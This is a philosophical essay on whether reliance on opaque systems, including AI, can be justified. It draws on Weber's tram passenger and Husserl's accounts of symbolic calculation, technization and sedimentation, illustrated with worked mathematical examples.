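# Whether Reliance on Systems We Do Not Understand Can Be Justified

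## What it means to rely on something one does not understand

People rely every day on devices, medicines and procedures whose workings they cannot explain. Whether this is reasonable is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and the grounds of belief. In his lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) gave the well-known example of a tram passenger. Unless he is a physicist, the passenger has no idea what sets the tram in motion, and Weber added that he has no need to know. He "counts" on the tram to behave as usual and acts accordingly.

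Weber argued that scientific progress does not leave the average person knowing more about the conditions he lives under, but strengthens the belief that he could find out if he wished and that no mysterious forces are at work. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, was less at ease with the situation and compared science to a machine that anyone can learn to operate. Weber was not asking whether the passenger is entitled to rely on the tram. The passenger may have good reason to count on it, or he may simply be lucky that it runs. To tell which, we have to separate several things that people ordinarily group together as "knowing how it works".

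### Using a device, understanding it and knowing that it works

A person operates a device correctly when he produces the intended result by following a procedure, whether or not he knows why the procedure works. To understand why it works, he must grasp what the result depends on well enough to say how it would change if the parts or conditions changed. He can also know that the device works, in the plain sense of having good grounds for a true belief that it gives correct results. For example, a person can use the square-root key on a pocket calculator correctly, and know that it gives correct results, without understanding why it does.

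Suppose the calculator uses Heron's method, a procedure that goes back to antiquity. (Real calculators use various routines, but the choice makes no difference to the example.) To find the square root of a number a, the program starts from a guess x and replaces it with the average of x and a/x:

new x = (x + a/x) / 2

For a = 2 and a first guess of 1, the successive values are 1.5, 1.4166667, 1.4142157 and 1.4142136. The method works because a/x is too small whenever x is too large, and too large whenever x is too small, so the root always lies between them. The error shrinks quickly because each new error equals the square of the old one divided by 2x. Anyone who understands this can predict what would happen under other conditions. A poor first guess adds a few rounds, a negative one leads to the negative root, and a first guess of zero stops the procedure because it requires dividing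 by zero.

A pupil can operate a calculator correctly without understanding how it computes its answers, for example by typing 2 and pressing the root key to get 1.4142136. The programmer who wrote the routine understands it, but may borrow a model on which the root key comes before the number, press the keys in the wrong order and get an error message. A teacher who has never used the calculator and doesn't know how it computes its answers can still come to know that it works. She can watch the pupil, square each answer on paper and find that she gets the original number back, to within rounding, every time. She needs to know what a square root is, but she can know this without knowing how the calculator finds one.

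Much recent philosophy ties understanding to the ability to foresee changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of engines they have never seen before and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Stephen Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* describes a more modest account, with roots in Aristotle, in which a person who knows that an eclipse occurred comes to understand why it occurred when she learns its cause.

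The choice between these accounts matters to anyone who depends on experts. If knowing the cause is enough, an engineer can give the passenger understanding in one sentence, by telling him that an electric motor drives the wheels. If understanding requires the mechanic's ability, that sentence gives him little of it. The stricter account seems better where reliance is at stake, because being able to repeat the word "motor" does not help the passenger foresee when the tram will fail. A feeling of understanding is also unreliable. The same encyclopedia entry reports the psychologist Frank Keil's view that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gains lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they do not.

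### Whose ignorance it is

Weber's passenger does not understand how the tram works, but an engineer at the depot does, and the passenger could learn with some study.

Many people each understand part of an airliner, but nobody understands the whole. A specialist in turbine blades may know almost nothing about the flight-control software, and the pilot may know little about either. For some other things, nobody understands any part, or nobody understands the part that matters. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s, when no one could explain how it caused unconsciousness.

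*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes similar distinctions for AI systems. Some users lack the training to understand a system that a specialist could. Other systems have so many connections and numerical weights that even a specialist could not go through them all. Others may be impossible for any human to understand, whether developer or user, which philosophers call essential opacity.

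Weber's remark that one could learn how things work if one wished is true of the tram. It is less true of the airliner, since a passenger could learn any part of it but hardly all of it, and it is false of ether in the 1840s. Weber's second example, money, is harder to place. He wagered that if he asked the economists in his audience why money buys sometimes more and sometimes less, almost every one would give a different answer. An outsider who hears several confident and conflicting answers cannot tell whether one of the economists understands money or none does, and he would need to know this before trusting their confidence. The tram passenger can rely on engineers who understand the tram, whereas the early ether patient could rely only on surgeons who had seen the drug work, because nobody knew why it did.

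### Understanding an instrument and understanding the world through it

A driver who glances at the fuel gauge forms a belief about the petrol in the tank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher John Greco, calls the gauge the vehicle of her belief and the petrol its object. She may learn all she needs to know about the petrol without knowing what moves the needle, and a technician who has taken the gauge apart may understand it perfectly without knowing how full the tank is.

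The same separation appears in science. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan asked whether scientists give up understanding when they choose opaque machine-learning models over simple ones. In later work, she restated her answer that opacity alone need not prevent a model from helping to explain a phenomenon. The main difficulty is doubt about the connection between the model and what it models, which she calls "link uncertainty". She still thinks it matters which broad features a model relies on. Her case against the importance of the finer workings is incomplete, since details of those workings can be evidence about whether the connection holds.

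### Reliance, trust and reliability

To rely on a person or thing is to act or believe something on the assumption that it will perform as expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* cites Richard Holton's view that relying on an event means planning on it, which one can do despite having doubts. Most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus something more, such as an expectation of good will or a readiness to stop questioning. Annette Baier distinguished the two by how people react to failure. People may feel betrayed by a friend who lets them down, but only disappointed by an alarm clock that does not ring. By this test, Weber's passenger relies on the tram, and any trust he has is in the driver or the company.

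Reliability is a process's tendency to give correct results in a stated range of conditions, not an attitude towards the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) distinguishes how often a process in fact yields truths from its propensity to do so in other possible situations as well. If a broken calculator's display is stuck at 1.4142136 and its owner has only ever asked it for the square root of 2, every answer so far has been right. The calculator is still worthless, because its propensity to give right answers is very low: it would show the same number for any other calculation.

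A system is opaque to a person who cannot know or survey the steps that lead from its input to its output. Opacity varies independently of reliability. For example, forecasting the weather by tossing a coin is completely transparent but unreliable.

### Justified belief and justified action

Justification makes a belief, or a decision to rely on something, reasonable and not merely lucky. If a drawer holds two identical-looking calculators and one is broken, a pupil who happens to pick the working one will get the right answer, but he had no reason to expect it. His reliance on the calculator is what needs justifying. Bigdeli et al. (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, credit Wittgenstein with the point that a tool needs no justification as long as its use is justified, and conclude that a system need not be explainable for its use to be justifiable.

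Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes accessibilism, a version of internalism, as the view that what justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer on reflection. An internalist of this kind would ask what the passenger himself could cite in favour of the tram, such as his memory of earlier journeys. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it, even if the believer cannot show that the process is reliable. Alvin Goldman, who gave reliabilism its best-known statement in 1979, did not specify exactly what share of the beliefs a process produces must be true, though it must be well above half.

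A justified belief in an output does not yet make it reasonable to act on that output. Let p be the probability that the output is correct, B the benefit of acting on a correct one and C the cost of acting on a wrong one, both measured against not acting at all. Acting pays on average only if pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which comes to

p > C / (B + C)

When the possible loss is 99 times the possible gain, relying on a system is worth the risk only if the chance that it works exceeds 99 percent. A pupil may reasonably believe an answer from a calculator that is right 98 times in 100, and write it down, but an engineer who uses the same calculator to choose a crane cable ought to check the answer. It can also be reasonable to rely on something without believing that it will work, as when a dying patient takes a drug that he expects to fail because no other treatment is available.

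Sullivan (2022) argues in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* that when a wrong inference would do more harm, scientists should test a model more strictly against the world and also provide greater transparency. The demand for transparency is more contestable, because it assumes that looking inside a model adds something that further testing would not.

Acting on a model's output can also affect other people. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) therefore separates epistemic justification, which depends on the model's reliability, from moral justification, which includes fairness, legitimacy and the well-being of the people affected. An unreliable model will nearly always fail on moral grounds too, but a reliable one can still be unfair to someone, such as a loan applicant.

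### What people mean when they say they do not understand an algorithm

"I don't understand it" can mean different things. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) distinguishes several problems behind this complaint when it is about artificial neural networks, which are programs that adjust large numbers of internal values to fit examples. His argument is philosophical and not based on a survey of users, so it shows what the complaint can mean but not how often people mean each thing.

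Someone may want to know which parts of the input most influenced the system's output. Demichelis recalls an image classifier that equated snowy landscapes with wolves, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. Methods that estimate how much each part of a picture contributed can expose such a mistake. Someone may instead want to know how the system functions, and even full access may help little with this, since one can read the number 0.42 at neuron 456 and have no idea what it stands for. Or they may want to know the rule of application, meaning what makes the system call one animal a cat and another a dog. Demichelis, drawing on Wittgenstein, thinks there is no such rule to find, because the system learned the words from examples of their use.

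The scope of the question varies too. A rejected applicant wants to know why the bank's system turned her down, while an auditor may want to know what affects its loan decisions in general. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) adopts Søgaard's further distinction between not knowing why a network gives a certain output for a certain input and not knowing why training produced the network's internal values.

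*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) notes that people use the phrase "black box" both to admit ignorance and to protest that opacity blocks public scrutiny. The protest is hardly about mechanism, and neither a list of the system's weights nor proof of its accuracy would answer it.

Demichelis calls human language use a black box because people, too, cannot state the rule by which they tell cats from dogs. If he is right about such rules, a very strict demand for understanding would also rule out reasonable reliance on other people, such as taking a friend's word that there is a cat on the roof.

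### The argument that reliance requires understanding

Looser versions of the demand are harder to dismiss. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a work on semi-autonomous cars, states that drivers cannot adequately monitor systems they do not understand. The claim is plausible, at least for a driver who has no idea what the car's sensors depend on and so cannot tell when to take back the wheel. Stated for reliance in general, the thought becomes an argument:

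1. Justified reliance needs grounds for expecting success.
2. Only understanding why a thing works gives such grounds.
3. Therefore, reliance without understanding is unjustified.

The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks Weber's passenger is reasonable must reject a premise. Few would reject (1), which distinguishes relying from gambling. But internalists and reliabilists will disagree about whether the passenger must be able to cite his grounds.

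Premise (2) is much easier to dispute. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) in effect denies it, arguing that people trust one another although human beings are opaque, and that a system gives its users more reason to think it reliable as it keeps passing varied tests. The comparison with people is only partly convincing, because people usually understand something of one another's motives and can ask for reasons. The appeal to tests is harder to answer. The teacher who checked the calculator's answers by squaring them had grounds for expecting the next one to be right, even though she did not understand how the calculator produced them. A defender of (2) has to hold either that her grounds were no good or that they depended on understanding after all, perhaps her own grasp of arithmetic or that of the engineers who built the machine.

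## Husserl on calculating without insight and on the skilled practitioner

Husserl trained as a mathematician, and he first encountered the problem of relying on what one does not understand when he studied arithmetic. For centuries, mathematicians had got correct results by calculating with negative, irrational and imaginary numbers, though they disagreed about what these numbers were. In his preface to the *Logical Investigations*, Husserl recalled that questions about the concepts and methods of mathematics had repeatedly delayed his attempt to clarify the subject philosophically, and finally interrupted it.

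### True results from steps nobody could interpret

A famous early case comes from the Italian algebraist Rafael Bombelli, whose *Algebra* appeared in 1572. He considered the equation

x³ = 15x + 4

Girolamo Cardano had published a formula in 1545 for equations of the form x³ = px + q:

x = ∛(q/2 + √D) + ∛(q/2 − √D), where D = (q/2)² − (p/3)³

Here q/2 is 2 and p/3 is 5, so D is 4 − 125, or −121. The formula gives

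x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

No positive or negative number has −121 as its square, so as far as anyone could tell at the time, the expression stood for nothing. Bombelli calculated with it anyway. He treated the square root of −1, which mathematicians now write as i, as a quantity that obeys the ordinary rules of algebra and whose square is −1. The square root of −121 is then 11i, and the first cube root turns out to be 2 + i, because

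(2 + i)³ = 8 + 12i + 6i² + i³ = 8 + 12i − 6 − i = 2 + 11i

In the same way, the second cube root is 2 − i. Adding the two roots gives (2 + i) + (2 − i) = 4, because the imaginary parts cancel. Anyone can confirm the answer by substitution, since 4³ and 15 × 4 + 4 both equal 64.

Bombelli admitted that the procedure had long seemed to him to rest on sophistry. The substitution gave him good grounds for accepting the answer, just as squaring the calculator's answers gave the teacher grounds for accepting them. But it did not show why calculating with impossible quantities should produce a possible one.

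The philosopher George Berkeley made a similar complaint about the calculus in *The Analyst* (1734). He disputed the mathematicians' reasoning but not their conclusions. For example, he argued that in finding the tangent to a parabola, they made two mistakes that cancelled out.

For example, suppose we want the slope of the curve y² = 4x at the point where x is 1 and y is 2. If we move 3 units to the right, y becomes 4, so the curve rises by 2. (Mathematicians used infinitely small steps, but a large step makes the errors visible.) The rule of the calculus leaves out the square of the rise and so gives a rise of 3, which is 1 too many. The mathematician then treats this piece of the curve as part of the tangent, which actually rises by 3 over that distance. This second mistake understates the rise by 1 and cancels the first, so the slope comes out correctly as 3/3, or 1.

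Berkeley concluded that people who reason like this arrive "though not at science, yet at truth". But his own analysis partly corrects this fault. The two errors cancel for a step of any size, so anyone who has followed Berkeley can see that the correct answer was no accident, at least for the parabola.

### Numbers grasped directly and numbers reached by signs

In his first book, *Philosophy of Arithmetic* (1891), Husserl found a gap between calculation and insight even in schoolroom arithmetic. In *Husserl's Early Semiotics and Number Signs* (2017), Thomas Byrne explains Husserl's account with three toothpicks. A person notices each toothpick, considers them together and disregards everything about them except that each is a something. She then has the number three itself before her mind. Husserl called this an authentic presentation.

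Human beings can grasp only small numbers directly. Husserl put the limit at five, ten or twelve in different passages. A person looking at 38 toothpicks can't just see that there are 38. She has to count them, and she ends up with the sign "38".

Nearly all calculation therefore means deriving signs from other signs by fixed rules. To divide 248 by 8, a pupil says that 8 goes into 24 three times and into 8 once, and writes 31. He needs only the ten digits, his multiplication tables and the rules for the columns, and never thinks of 248 things sorted into eight groups. Husserl held that in practice people could do all their counting and calculating without going back to the concepts of number.

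The method works because the signs are put together in the same way as the numbers they stand for. The sign "248" stands for two hundreds, four tens and eight ones. When the pupil divides 24 by 8, he is sharing out 24 tens into eight lots of three tens, although he may not know it. As Byrne explains, Husserl thought this shared structure ties each large number to exactly one sign, even though nobody can compare the number and the sign directly. Husserl criticised the scientists Hermann von Helmholtz and Leopold Kronecker for taking the signs to be the numbers themselves. Someone who makes this mistake has no reason to ask why rules for handling signs should yield truths about numbers.

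Husserl applied the same distinction to logic in an 1891 review of Ernst Schröder, who had presented his algebra of logic as a theory of valid thinking. Willard (1979), in *Husserl's Critique of 'Extensional' Logic*, quotes Husserl's reply that calculation "is a blind procedure with symbols". It replaces deduction and spares people the effort, but is not itself deduction. A person can follow the rules of the algebra with full confidence in the result, and can use them to test a conclusion someone else reached by thinking, but cannot tell from them whether that person reasoned correctly. Husserl also pointed out that George Boole, W. S. Jevons and Schröder solved the same problems by very different methods, which would be odd if their formulas described how people infer.

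Husserl also argued that the algebra could not justify its own rules. To explain why they can be trusted, someone has to look beyond the algebra and examine how its signs relate to the thoughts they replace.

### How a surrogate stands in for the thing meant

Husserl had tried to give such an explanation the year before in *On the Logic of Signs* (1890), an essay he left unpublished. He extended the inquiry there from numbers to thinking in general. A surrogate, as he uses the term there, is a sign or simpler idea that a person reasons with in place of the thing meant.

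Husserl compared symbols to tools and machines. A schoolboy with a compass draws a better circle than the best draughtsman can freehand, and a weak, inexperienced person who can work a machine produces far more than a strong expert without one. A child who has learnt to calculate can solve problems that defeated the greatest mathematicians of antiquity. Husserl called general arithmetic the most admirable of all mental machines. He returned to the comparison in his last book, the *Crisis*, where he was much more worried about what operating such machines does to science.

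Husserl holds that ordinary thinking also relies largely on surrogates. When someone hears the word "sphere", the image of a ball may flash into her mind, and she attends only to its shape. The image then fades, leaving only the word. If she needs the geometrical definition or a theorem, she recalls it. Throughout, she believes she is thinking of the sphere itself.

In this example the surrogate is only a convenience, since she could call up the full concept whenever she wanted. Other surrogates stand for things that a person cannot have before her at the time, such as a picture in the next room. Still others stand for things she can never have before her, such as a past event, another person's mind or a large number.

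Husserl then argued that people have no right to reason in this way, because they pass from one idea to the next by association, without any reason to think that what holds of the surrogate also holds of the thing it stands for. Their conclusions can still be true, and Husserl thought it remarkable that they mostly are, since a blind mechanism of this sort might have led people mostly into error. He mentioned Hume's suggestion that nature was wise to entrust such a vital activity to a kind of instinct, and noted that more recent writers might prefer a Darwinian explanation. He set both aside because he wanted to know what about the process itself makes its results true.

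For simple judgements, Husserl's answer was that the surrogate shares the relevant feature with the thing. Byrne (2017), in *Surrogates and Empty Intentions*, illustrates this with a blue coffee cup. A friend asks on the telephone what colour the cup is, and the owner pictures a rough blue circle and answers "blue". The circle has no handle and holds no coffee, but it matches the cup in colour, which is all the friend asked about. The owner could not have used the same image to tell whether the cup was chipped.

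### What happens when the surrogate does not fit

This explains why a good surrogate gives a correct answer, but thinkers also need a way to exclude bad ones. On Byrne's reading, Husserl relied on thought stopping when a surrogate doesn't match its object. If the word "cup" called up a red circle, the thinker would notice the difference and look at the cup instead.

Byrne objects that she could notice the difference only if she had both the colour of the cup and the red circle before her mind to compare. But the surrogate was supposed to save her effort, and just looking at the cup would have been less work. Byrne concludes that Husserl's theory fails at this point.

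Husserl's wording supports a more modest reading. In the passage that Byrne cites, a failure of memory stops the flow of thought. When memory does not supply what is needed, Husserl writes, understanding ends at once and we notice that we lack the true concept. A person can notice this lack without comparing anything. For example, someone who tries and fails to recall the definition of an ellipse knows that it is missing without having it in front of her.

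Byrne's objection then loses much of its force, but the safeguard is weaker than he supposes. It stops a person when memory supplies nothing, but not when memory promptly supplies an error, such as a red cup or a wrong definition of an ellipse. Similarly, a calculator that shows an error message when it cannot find an answer may still show a wrong number without warning. Husserl assumed that memory works dependably, which is a large part of what he had set out to explain.

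With large numbers, we cannot compare the sign with the original, since nobody can hold 7,486 things in mind as 7,486. The signs' dependability must come from how they are built, and Husserl's explanation is much more convincing for numbers than for cups.

### When a mechanical procedure is justified

The same essay deals with reasoning in which a person merely follows a pattern of words or letters. For example, if a is greater than b, b is greater than c, and c is greater than e, then a is greater than e. Someone who has thought through a few such inferences soon stops thinking about the quantities. She sees the pattern and writes down the first letter, "is greater than" and the last letter.

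According to Husserl, such a habit gives true conclusions only if each expression has a single meaning in its context, the connections between the words match the connections between the thoughts, and the form of the premises alone fixes the conclusion. Otherwise, following the pattern can lead to a false conclusion. For example, a stale sandwich is better than nothing, and nothing is better than a long life, but it doesn't follow that a stale sandwich is better than a long life. The inference fails because "nothing" stands where a name should be but doesn't name anything.

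When these conditions hold, the blind habit works whether or not the person knows that they hold. If she does know, she has a good reason to follow the pattern without thinking about the quantities, and she can be certain that the conclusion is correct. She still handles the letters just as mechanically. Husserl therefore required only that she have understood why steps of that form lead from truths to truths, not that she have insight at every step of a calculation.

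On this basis he distinguished reaching a truth from knowing it. A procedure with signs gives knowledge, in his sense, only if its user sees why it must lead to the truth. By this standard, the pupil who presses the root key and the programmer who understands the routine both reach a truth when the display shows 1.4142136, but only the programmer knows it.

The algebraists who followed Bombelli did no better than the pupil. Husserl observed that they checked the consequences of using imaginary numbers, found them correct, and after countless successes came to trust the methods without reservation. He did not want to forbid this, but he wrote that unexamined procedures with signs usually but not always give correct results, so science should accept only those that someone has justified.

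Husserl saw that the history of arithmetic could be used against him, since arithmetic had flourished without any such justification. He replied that it had grown by a kind of natural selection, in which mathematicians eliminated errors one by one over centuries of dispute about negative, imaginary and infinitely small quantities. He thought that with insight into their methods they would have advanced quickly and surely.

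The claim about speed is doubtful. Mathematicians found a satisfactory interpretation of imaginary numbers only around 1800. If Bombelli's successors had waited for it, they would have gone without two centuries of results that made an interpretation worth looking for. The appeal to natural selection also gives considerable support to relying on methods we don't understand, because a method that has survived centuries of correction is much better justified than a lucky guess, even if none of its users can explain it.

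In 1901 Husserl outlined to the mathematicians of Göttingen how calculating with imaginary numbers might be justified. Suppose that a theory of the real numbers (the ordinary numbers, without i) settles every question that can be put in its own terms, and that a wider theory, which adds i, contains no contradiction. If the wider theory yields a result about real numbers, the narrower theory must either prove or disprove that result. It cannot disprove it, because the wider theory includes everything in the narrower one and would then contradict itself. The result can therefore be proved without i, so using imaginary numbers to reach it was safe.

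Bombelli's substitution confirmed a single answer, whereas Husserl's argument covers every such calculation in advance, provided its assumptions hold. It also shows where confidence should stop, because it works only if the narrower theory leaves no questions open. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms for whole-number arithmetic that a person could specify leaves some questions open, so Husserl's argument cannot be used there. Someone who knew only that such detours had always worked would have had no warning of this limit.

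### The artist, the mechanic and the philosopher

By 1901 Husserl had given up the idea that signs work as surrogates. In the *Logical Investigations*, as Byrne explains, he held that a person can mean an absent thing without putting something else in its place. For example, the owner of an absent cup can speak of it without mistaking an image for it. Husserl compared the signs of arithmetic to chess pieces, which get their meaning in the game from the rules for moving them.

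Husserl was still concerned with successful work that its practitioners cannot fully explain when he wrote *Logical Investigations*. Its first volume, the *Prolegomena to Pure Logic* (1900), discusses two kinds of skilled person. In section 4, on the theoretical incompleteness of the separate sciences, Husserl begins with the artist, who handles his material with a sure hand and is often just as sure in judging finished works, but can seldom state the principles of his art. He relies on trained powers and cultivated taste.

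Husserl thought that a mathematician, physicist or astronomer can do work of the first importance without understanding the ultimate grounds of what they do. In his view, even people who are masters of mathematical methods, and who invent new ones, often cannot explain why the methods are valid or what their limits are.

In section 71, Husserl compares the mathematician to a mechanic, who builds machines without needing ultimate insight into nature and its laws. The mathematician likewise builds theories of numbers and quantities without ultimate insight into what a theory is. Husserl uses "insight" to mean seeing for oneself the grounds that make a result true or a method valid.

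Husserl put artists and calculators together because both lack a theory of what they do. But the artist has no rule that he could give a beginner, whereas the pupil who divides 248 by 8 follows rules that any textbook can print. Gilbert Ryle and Michael Polanyi later gave reasons for distinguishing skill from rule-following.

The mechanic knows what will happen if a gear wears down or a belt slips, and he can design the next machine to prevent it. He understands why his machine works in the ordinary sense that he can foresee the effects of changes. In this respect he is much more like the engineer at Weber's tram depot than the passenger. Husserl held that the mechanic lacks insight into the ultimate grounds, but that is a far more demanding standard, which hardly anyone who builds or repairs things has ever met.

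Husserl concluded from the comparison with the mechanic that mathematicians and philosophers should divide the labour. Mathematicians should construct theories and solve formal problems, including those of formal logic. He thought the philosophers who resented them for taking over the theory of the syllogism were wrong. Philosophers should ask what a number, a proof or a theory is, and what makes knowledge by such means possible, rather than correct mathematicians' results or do their work for them.

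Husserl therefore accepted that work without ultimate insight is legitimate, and he admired what it had achieved. But he denied that it is complete knowledge, which he thought required combining the mathematician's constructions with the philosopher's inquiry.

The denial does not make it unreasonable to rely on such work. An engineer who uses imaginary numbers to design an electrical circuit can have excellent grounds for expecting it to work, even if neither he nor his colleagues could say what an imaginary number is. On Husserl's own account, mathematicians came to trust these numbers by checking one consequence after another, which is evidence against the premise that only understanding gives grounds for expecting success. He would have replied that such checks fall short of certainty and do not show where a method will fail. The second point seems stronger, because people rely on many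 things without being certain of them, but they need to know when to stop relying on them.

The division of labour also left a difficulty that Husserl did not resolve. In 1890 he had said that a procedure gives knowledge only to someone who sees for himself why it must lead to the truth. If the philosopher has the insight and the mathematician does the calculating, the mathematician still lacks that insight. He can take the philosopher's word that the methods he uses are sound, but then he is relying on testimony.

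## Husserl's comparison of science to a machine, and the replies

Husserl had proposed that mathematicians do the calculating while philosophers ask what makes the results knowledge. In his last book, *The Crisis of European Sciences and Transcendental Phenomenology*, he argued that hardly anyone had asked the philosophers' question since Galileo's time. He published the first two parts in a Belgrade journal in 1936 because the Nazi regime had kept him from publishing in Germany.

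In the long section 9, Husserl describes how physics became mathematical, focusing mainly on Galileo. As Moran (2012) points out in *Galileo's revolution and the origins of modern science*, Husserl had no training as a historian of science, so we should not expect accurate detail from him. For example, Galileo stated his laws of motion as proportions between lines, and it was Descartes and others who turned geometry into algebra. Such corrections do little to weaken Husserl's argument, which is about how later scientists use inherited methods, whoever invented them.

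### From measuring fields to calculating with letters

On Husserl's account, geometry grew out of practical measurement. With better tools, a carpenter can plane a straighter edge. No edge is ever perfectly straight, but if we imagine the edge improving without end, we arrive at the idea of a perfectly straight line. Husserl called ideas of this kind limit-shapes. Geometers reasoned about limit-shapes instead of planks and fields, and so reached an exactness that no measurement has.

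Suppose a square field measures 13 metres on each side. Two lines, each drawn 10 metres from one edge, cut it into a square of 10 metres by 10, a square of 3 by 3, and two strips of 10 by 3. The area is 100 + 9 + 60, or 169 square metres. A real field is only roughly square, but for an ideal square with sides of length a + b, the same cuts always give

(a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b²

Euclid proved this as a statement about squares and rectangles, and anyone who draws the figure can see why it is true. A pupil who has learnt algebra can get the same result by multiplying out the brackets, without thinking of a square. In part f of section 9, Husserl describes how people lose sight of the geometrical meaning during such a calculation and remember only at the end that "the numbers signify magnitudes". He accepts that algebraists still think and invent, and may make great discoveries, but he says their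 signs have acquired a different, merely symbolic meaning without anyone noticing.

Part f also deals with the formulas of physics. If air resistance is small, a stone dropped from rest falls a distance of d metres in t seconds, where

d = 4.9t²

Husserl regarded formulas like this as the decisive achievement of physics, because they let people predict what they will observe in everyday life. To find how long the stone takes to fall 19.6 metres, a pupil works out that t² is 4, so t is either 2 or −2. He has learnt to cross out negative answers, so he writes "2 seconds" and is right.

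The pupil may not know what the −2 refers to. The same formula describes a stone thrown straight up that reaches its highest point when t is 0. When t is −2, the stone is 19.6 metres below that point and still rising. To see this, the pupil has to stop manipulating symbols and think about what t and d measure.

### How a method becomes a technique

Husserl calls what has happened to this pupil technization, in which a method becomes a routine that people apply without insight into its meaning. In part g, he writes that a mathematician can operate with letters and signs such as + and = according to rules, much as people play cards or chess. A mathematician who works this way leaves out the original thinking that gave the procedure its meaning and its results their truth.

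Woelert, in *Husserl on symbolic technologies and meaning-constitution*, distinguishes technization from formalization, though the two are easily confused. To formalize is to replace particular things with an empty "something in general", as when a and b stand for any lengths. Technization may follow when people have become so used to the formal method that their thinking grows quick, effortless and somewhat mechanical.

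Husserl called technization legitimate and even necessary, as long as people practise the method with full awareness of what they are doing. He therefore accepted algebra itself, but saw a problem when one generation teaches the next the rules without explaining what they are for.

### The machine

In part h (p. 52 of David Carr's English translation), Husserl asks whether science and its method do not resemble a machine that is reliable and obviously useful. Anyone can learn to operate such a machine correctly without understanding at all the "inner possibility and necessity" of what it accomplishes.

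Husserl does not define this phrase, but the pages before it suggest what he meant. Understanding the possibility of the accomplishment means understanding how someone can learn about fields and stones by moving letters around on paper. Understanding its necessity means seeing why the result must hold, not just that it has held so far. For (a + b)², the drawing of the square provides both kinds of understanding, because the letters stand for lengths and the four pieces fill the square whatever those lengths are.

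In physics, algebra shows that t must be 2 or −2 if the law of falling bodies is true, but only observation supports the law itself. Husserl accepted this, and wrote that a law of nature remains a hypothesis no matter how often experiments confirm it. At most, a physicist can see that the prediction necessarily follows from the law.

Husserl's charge is that the people who operate the machine cannot state what its results mean or why they hold, though he calls the machine reliable in the same sentence. As in 1900, he includes scientists as well as laymen, and he now calls the scientists at best brilliant technicians of the method.

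Husserl argued that this ignorance does harm even when the results are right, because people draw false conclusions from them. Galileo held that colours, tastes and smells exist only in the perceiver, and that bodies themselves have only properties such as shape, size and motion, which geometry can describe. Husserl thought Galileo's successors had dressed the world in a "garb of ideas" and mistaken a method for reality. A physicist who says that a tomato is not really red, because his equations include only wavelengths, may still predict every measurement of the light it reflects. Husserl may be wrong about colour, but more successful measurements would not settle whether he is.

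Husserl immediately raises a difficulty for the comparison. The designer of an ordinary machine understood how it would work before anyone built it. If someone had designed geometry, or science, from an equally complete scientific understanding, that understanding would itself have been a science and would have needed a designer too, and so on without end. Husserl compares the problem to that of instinct, as he had in 1890, and speaks of a hidden reason that recognises itself as reason only afterwards.

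The difficulty is more serious than Husserl's brief treatment suggests. Someone who understood the routine programmed the pupil's calculator, but nobody with that kind of understanding designed science as a whole. Husserl in effect concedes that people can develop a reliable method before anyone has insight into it, as mathematicians did with imaginary numbers.

### Whether the complaint is that science has lost its meaning for life

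Many readers have taken Husserl to be complaining that science no longer helps people to live. Carr gives this reading in *On history and the life-world*, where he describes the crisis of European science as the loss of its meaning for life. In his account, scientific theory had moved towards a universe far removed from the world people live in and a conception of man in which they no longer recognised themselves.

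Trizio (2016), in *What is the Crisis of Western Sciences?*, argues that this confuses the crisis of the sciences with their loss of meaning for life. Husserl opens the book by saying that a science is in crisis only when its "genuine scientific character" has become questionable, meaning the way it has set its task and developed a method for it. He discusses the loss of meaning in the next section, where he puts the word "crisis" in quotation marks. On Trizio's reading, Husserl is reporting a widespread and justified complaint there, and gives his own account only in section 5. On that account, the sciences are in crisis because philosophy, which should have grounded them, has itself failed to become a science, and their loss of meaning for life is a further consequence.

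Trizio also insists that Husserl never reduced science to successful prediction. If a technique made good predictions but brought nobody closer to the truth about its subject, Husserl would not have called it a science, let alone a science in crisis.

The quotation marks are weak evidence by themselves, but Trizio's distinction fits the machine passage well, because either complaint can apply without the other. An engineer who cannot say why the methods of physics hold is in the position of Husserl's machine operator, even if physics matters enormously to his life. The comparison does not fit a physicist who sees exactly why those methods hold but finds no guidance in physics about how to live.

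### Sedimentation and reactivation

Husserl worked out a remedy in "The Origin of Geometry", written in 1936 and published in 1939, the year after his death. Once someone has written a discovery down, other people can use the result without repeating the thinking that led to it. They build new results on it, and others build on those. Husserl called this sedimentation, because earlier meanings end up beneath later ones like layers of silt.

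Husserl saw a benefit in sedimentation as well as a danger. As Woelert explains, Husserl held that written signs let people separated by distance or centuries return to the same meaning. Without writing, a theorem would not last, and so could not belong to everyone. But readers usually take in the meaning passively, which Husserl considered a constant danger to thought.

Husserl warned that people can go on drawing correct consequences from a sentence indefinitely without recovering the insight behind it. For example, someone may read that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees and infer that each angle of an equilateral triangle is 60 degrees, without seeing why the angles add up to 180.

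To recover it, she has to redo the original thinking, which Husserl called reactivation. She draws a line through the top corner of the triangle, parallel to the base. The two angles at the base reappear on either side of the top angle, and the three together make a straight line. Husserl thought she must also see how anyone gets from ink lines, which have thickness and wobble, to the ideal lines the theorem is about.

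For Husserl, a person doesn't need to know who first proved a theorem, or when. He was interested in what Woelert calls internal history, the order in which one meaning depends on another, and he kept it apart from the history of names and dates. He complained that schools hand pupils ready-made concepts and illustrate them with drawn figures. Because applied geometry works in practice, few people then ask what its methods mean.

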